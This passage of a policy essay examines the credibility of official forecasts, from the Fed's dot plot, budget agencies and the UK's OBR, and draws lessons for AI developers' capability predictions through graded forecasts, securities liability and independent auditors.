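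The evidence that projections constrain officials is mixed. Warsh cites Christina and David Romer, who concluded from the experience of 2021 that guidance can slow the response to changed conditions. Mahedy (2026), in *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting*, harshly criticizes how Warsh has managed the change but agrees that policymakers were "becoming cornered by their publicly released forecasts." But officials projected four rate increases for 2016 and made one, so their projections didn't constrain them much that year.

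Warsh also cites *Anchored to the Dot Plot* on how slowly forecasters move away from old projections. But the study concluded that official guidance can improve average accuracy even as it slows the response to news. That is at least as good a reason to update the projections more often as it is to drop them.

Other critics think the forecasts aren't worth much. The economist Martin Barnes, in *The Fed*, a November 2026 commentary, writes that they rarely differ from the consensus. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, calls the dot plot more trouble than it's worth. Both may be right, but they can judge the forecasts only because the Fed published them.

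One official's silence doesn't stop the rest of an institution from giving guidance, either. Half of the 18 officials who did submit projections in June expected to raise rates by the end of the year, and a reporter told Warsh that markets had taken this as guidance. Fortune (2026) suggested that the chairman's silence might give his colleagues' remarks more weight.

Warsh appointed a task force to review the Fed's communications. According to the Federal Reserve's *Communications* (2026), its leaders are Peter Fisher of the University of Washington; Arminio Fraga, a former head of Brazil's central bank; and Mervyn King, a former head of the Bank of England. The review covers the projections, the press conferences, and the minutes and transcripts that researchers depend on. Warsh said in June that he hoped the work would finish by the end of the year. The task force had produced no result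 by mid-November, when Barnes described the task forces' conclusions as still to come. The quarterly projections have continued in the meantime.

Warsh's argument is about how to set interest rates well, and he may be right. But if an official writes down no forecast, outsiders will have nothing of his to check in the five-year release. Warsh could have recorded a forecast and sealed it without moving markets or committing himself in public.

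An AI developer could make the same argument against publishing dates, since a company that has promised a system by September may be reluctant to stop for safety problems in July. OpenAI's training pause in July 2026 didn't test this, because it was too short to keep the company from announcing its research intern on time.

### Giving the forecast to someone else

Governments have long faced this problem, because a finance minister who forecasts strong growth can promise more spending without promising higher taxes. The economist Jeffrey Frankel studied official forecasts in 33 countries in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011). On average, governments overestimated their budget balances by 0.2 percent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 percent two years ahead and 1.5 percent three years ahead. The bias was worse during booms.

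Frankel also found that official forecasts were more over-optimistic in countries bound by the euro area's budget rules, which limit deficits to 3 percent of GDP. A government about to break the limit can cut spending or predict more growth, and predicting more growth is much easier. AI developers' safety frameworks could create the same temptation. If a company has to add expensive safeguards once it expects a model to have some dangerous ability, it has a reason to predict that the model will be less capable.

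Chile did better. Its budget rule depends on estimates of the economy's normal output and the long-run price of copper, which a government could easily inflate. Since the early 2000s, panels of outside experts have supplied both. Frankel found no over-optimism in Chile's official forecasts, even in booms. But Chile is only one country, and a government willing to give up control of those estimates was probably more careful with money to begin with.

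The United Kingdom went further in 2010 and gave the whole forecast to a new body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The law entitles the OBR to the government information it needs, and the OBR publishes a review of its own errors each year.

Those errors have been large. In June 2010 the OBR expected the economy to grow by 2.8 percent in 2012, but actual growth was about half that. For years it predicted that productivity growth would return to roughly its pace before the financial crisis. In November 2017 it cut its productivity forecast by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year, and in November 2025 it cut the forecast again, to 1 percent. The OBR doesn't run for election, so its optimism was presumably sincere, and some of the optimism that Frankel found in finance ministries may have been too.

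Ministers also found a way around the OBR's independence. The OBR has to assume that the government will do what it says. For more than a decade, governments said they would raise fuel duty with inflation and then canceled the increase, so the official forecasts kept including revenue that never came in.

For AI, the equivalent would be a public body that publishes its own forecasts of capability and risk and has a legal right to see developers' unreleased test results and computing plans. Companies would worry about leaks, with some justification. In November 2025 the OBR accidentally put its budget forecast online before the chancellor's budget speech, and its chair resigned. A developer's training plans, if leaked in a similar way, would be worth a great deal to rivals. The body would also have the fuel duty problem, because its forecasts would rest on companies' stated plans.

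### Writing a forecast that someone else can grade

An easier option is to let the developer make the forecast but set the rules for judging it in advance. Superforecasters earned their name by answering hundreds of questions with set deadlines and criteria for judging the answers, although they had no power over the events they were predicting.

Anthropic's 2025 forecast to the White House shows what would have to change. The numbers in the rewritten version are only for illustration.

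| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Powerful AI emerges | One of the company's models completes, without help, at least 50 of 100 jobs that took its own research engineers two weeks or more |
| Deadline | "As soon as late 2026 or 2027" | December 31, 2027 |
| Probability | "Could" | 30 percent if the company's computing power at least doubles during 2027, and 15 percent if it doesn't |
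| Who decides | Nobody | An outside organization picks the jobs at random and publishes the result by March 31, 2028 |

The new version covers less than the original, since it tests one kind of work and leaves out the comparison with Nobel Prize winners. A company could add questions to cover the rest, but it couldn't argue afterward about whose work counted, as people did over Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code.

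Without the second probability, the company would be forecasting only the case in which its computing power doubled. If the forecast looked likely to fail in the fall, the company could void it by delaying a data center. A company that gives 70 percent to events with an even chance of happening will average a Brier score of 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50 percent. If it can void every forecast that is about to fail, its remaining forecasts will average 0.09.

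The grader has to be independent too. FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that forecasters predicted so well in 2025, is an awkward case. Its maker, Epoch AI, acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch withheld some problems for testing, but many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark hadn't known who was paying.

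Even with fixed rules, outsiders can't tell whether a forecast came true because the company predicted well or because it worked to make it come true. Choosing the jobs at random makes it harder for the company to have staff work only on what will be tested. Staff would have to improve the model at the company's work in general, which is close to what the forecast was about.

### Liability to investors

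In the United States, investors can sue a company that misleads them with a forecast, but the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 limits these suits. A listed company is generally protected if it labels the statement as a forecast and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It is also protected if the investors can't prove that it knew the forecast was false.

This safe harbor doesn't cover initial public offerings or companies that have yet to start filing regular reports. A developer going public therefore has no statutory protection for a dated prediction in its prospectus. Investors who sue over a false statement in the prospectus don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them.

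Courts, however, often excuse predictions that came with specific warnings, and in *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't untrue just because events contradict it. But an opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Suppose a developer's prospectus predicted powerful AI in 2027, but the typical employee in an internal poll expected it in 2031. Leaving out the poll could bring a legal penalty for shading the forecast, and such direct penalties are rare.

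US companies rarely put sales projections in the prospectus for an ordinary public offering, which the legal safe harbor for forecasts doesn't cover. Companies that went public around 2020 by merging with a listed shell company often did publish projections, because their lawyers thought the safe harbor covered mergers. Several electric-vehicle makers with almost no sales projected billions of dollars of revenue within a few years and fell far short. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission removed that protection for these mergers.

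Liability may therefore explain why Anthropic's filing was less specific about danger than its chief executive has been. The pressure should ease after the offering, since a developer that files regular reports can use the safe harbor, and its executives can go back to predicting specific years with warnings attached. Securities law protects people who buy the shares, so someone who chose a career because of an executive's prediction about jobs would have no claim under it.

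### Auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported on December 3 in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary and don't cover forecasts, though the January standards could add them.

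Auditors could check an AI company's forecasts without making their own. When accountants examine a company's financial forecast, they give an opinion on whether its assumptions are reasonable, not on whether it will come true. They also review managers' past estimates for bias. An auditor of an AI company could do both, and could also check whether the date an executive gives the public is the one the company uses to plan hiring and purchases of computing power. The auditor could publish the answer and keep the plans secret. A company could doctor its plans to match the public date, but it would then be spending money according to a date it didn't believe.

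Auditors' honesty depends a lot on who pays them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India*. Factories in Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The six AI companies are going to hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories normally did.

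### When silence is the cheapest answer

A company that publishes no forecasts has nothing to seal, grade or audit, and nobody can sue it for being wrong. If publishing a dated prediction carries a 1 percent risk of a $500 million settlement, the expected cost is $5 million, and the benefit goes mostly to other people. Stricter checks would make honest forecasts easier to recognize, but they would also lead some honest companies to publish none.

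A 1978 law requires the Fed to report to Congress twice a year, but Bernanke describes the report as almost entirely backward-looking. Its only forecasts are reprinted from policymakers' latest projections, which may be months old by then, and it gets little public attention. A law that required AI developers to forecast would probably produce similar reports unless it also specified the questions, the dates and the form of the answers.
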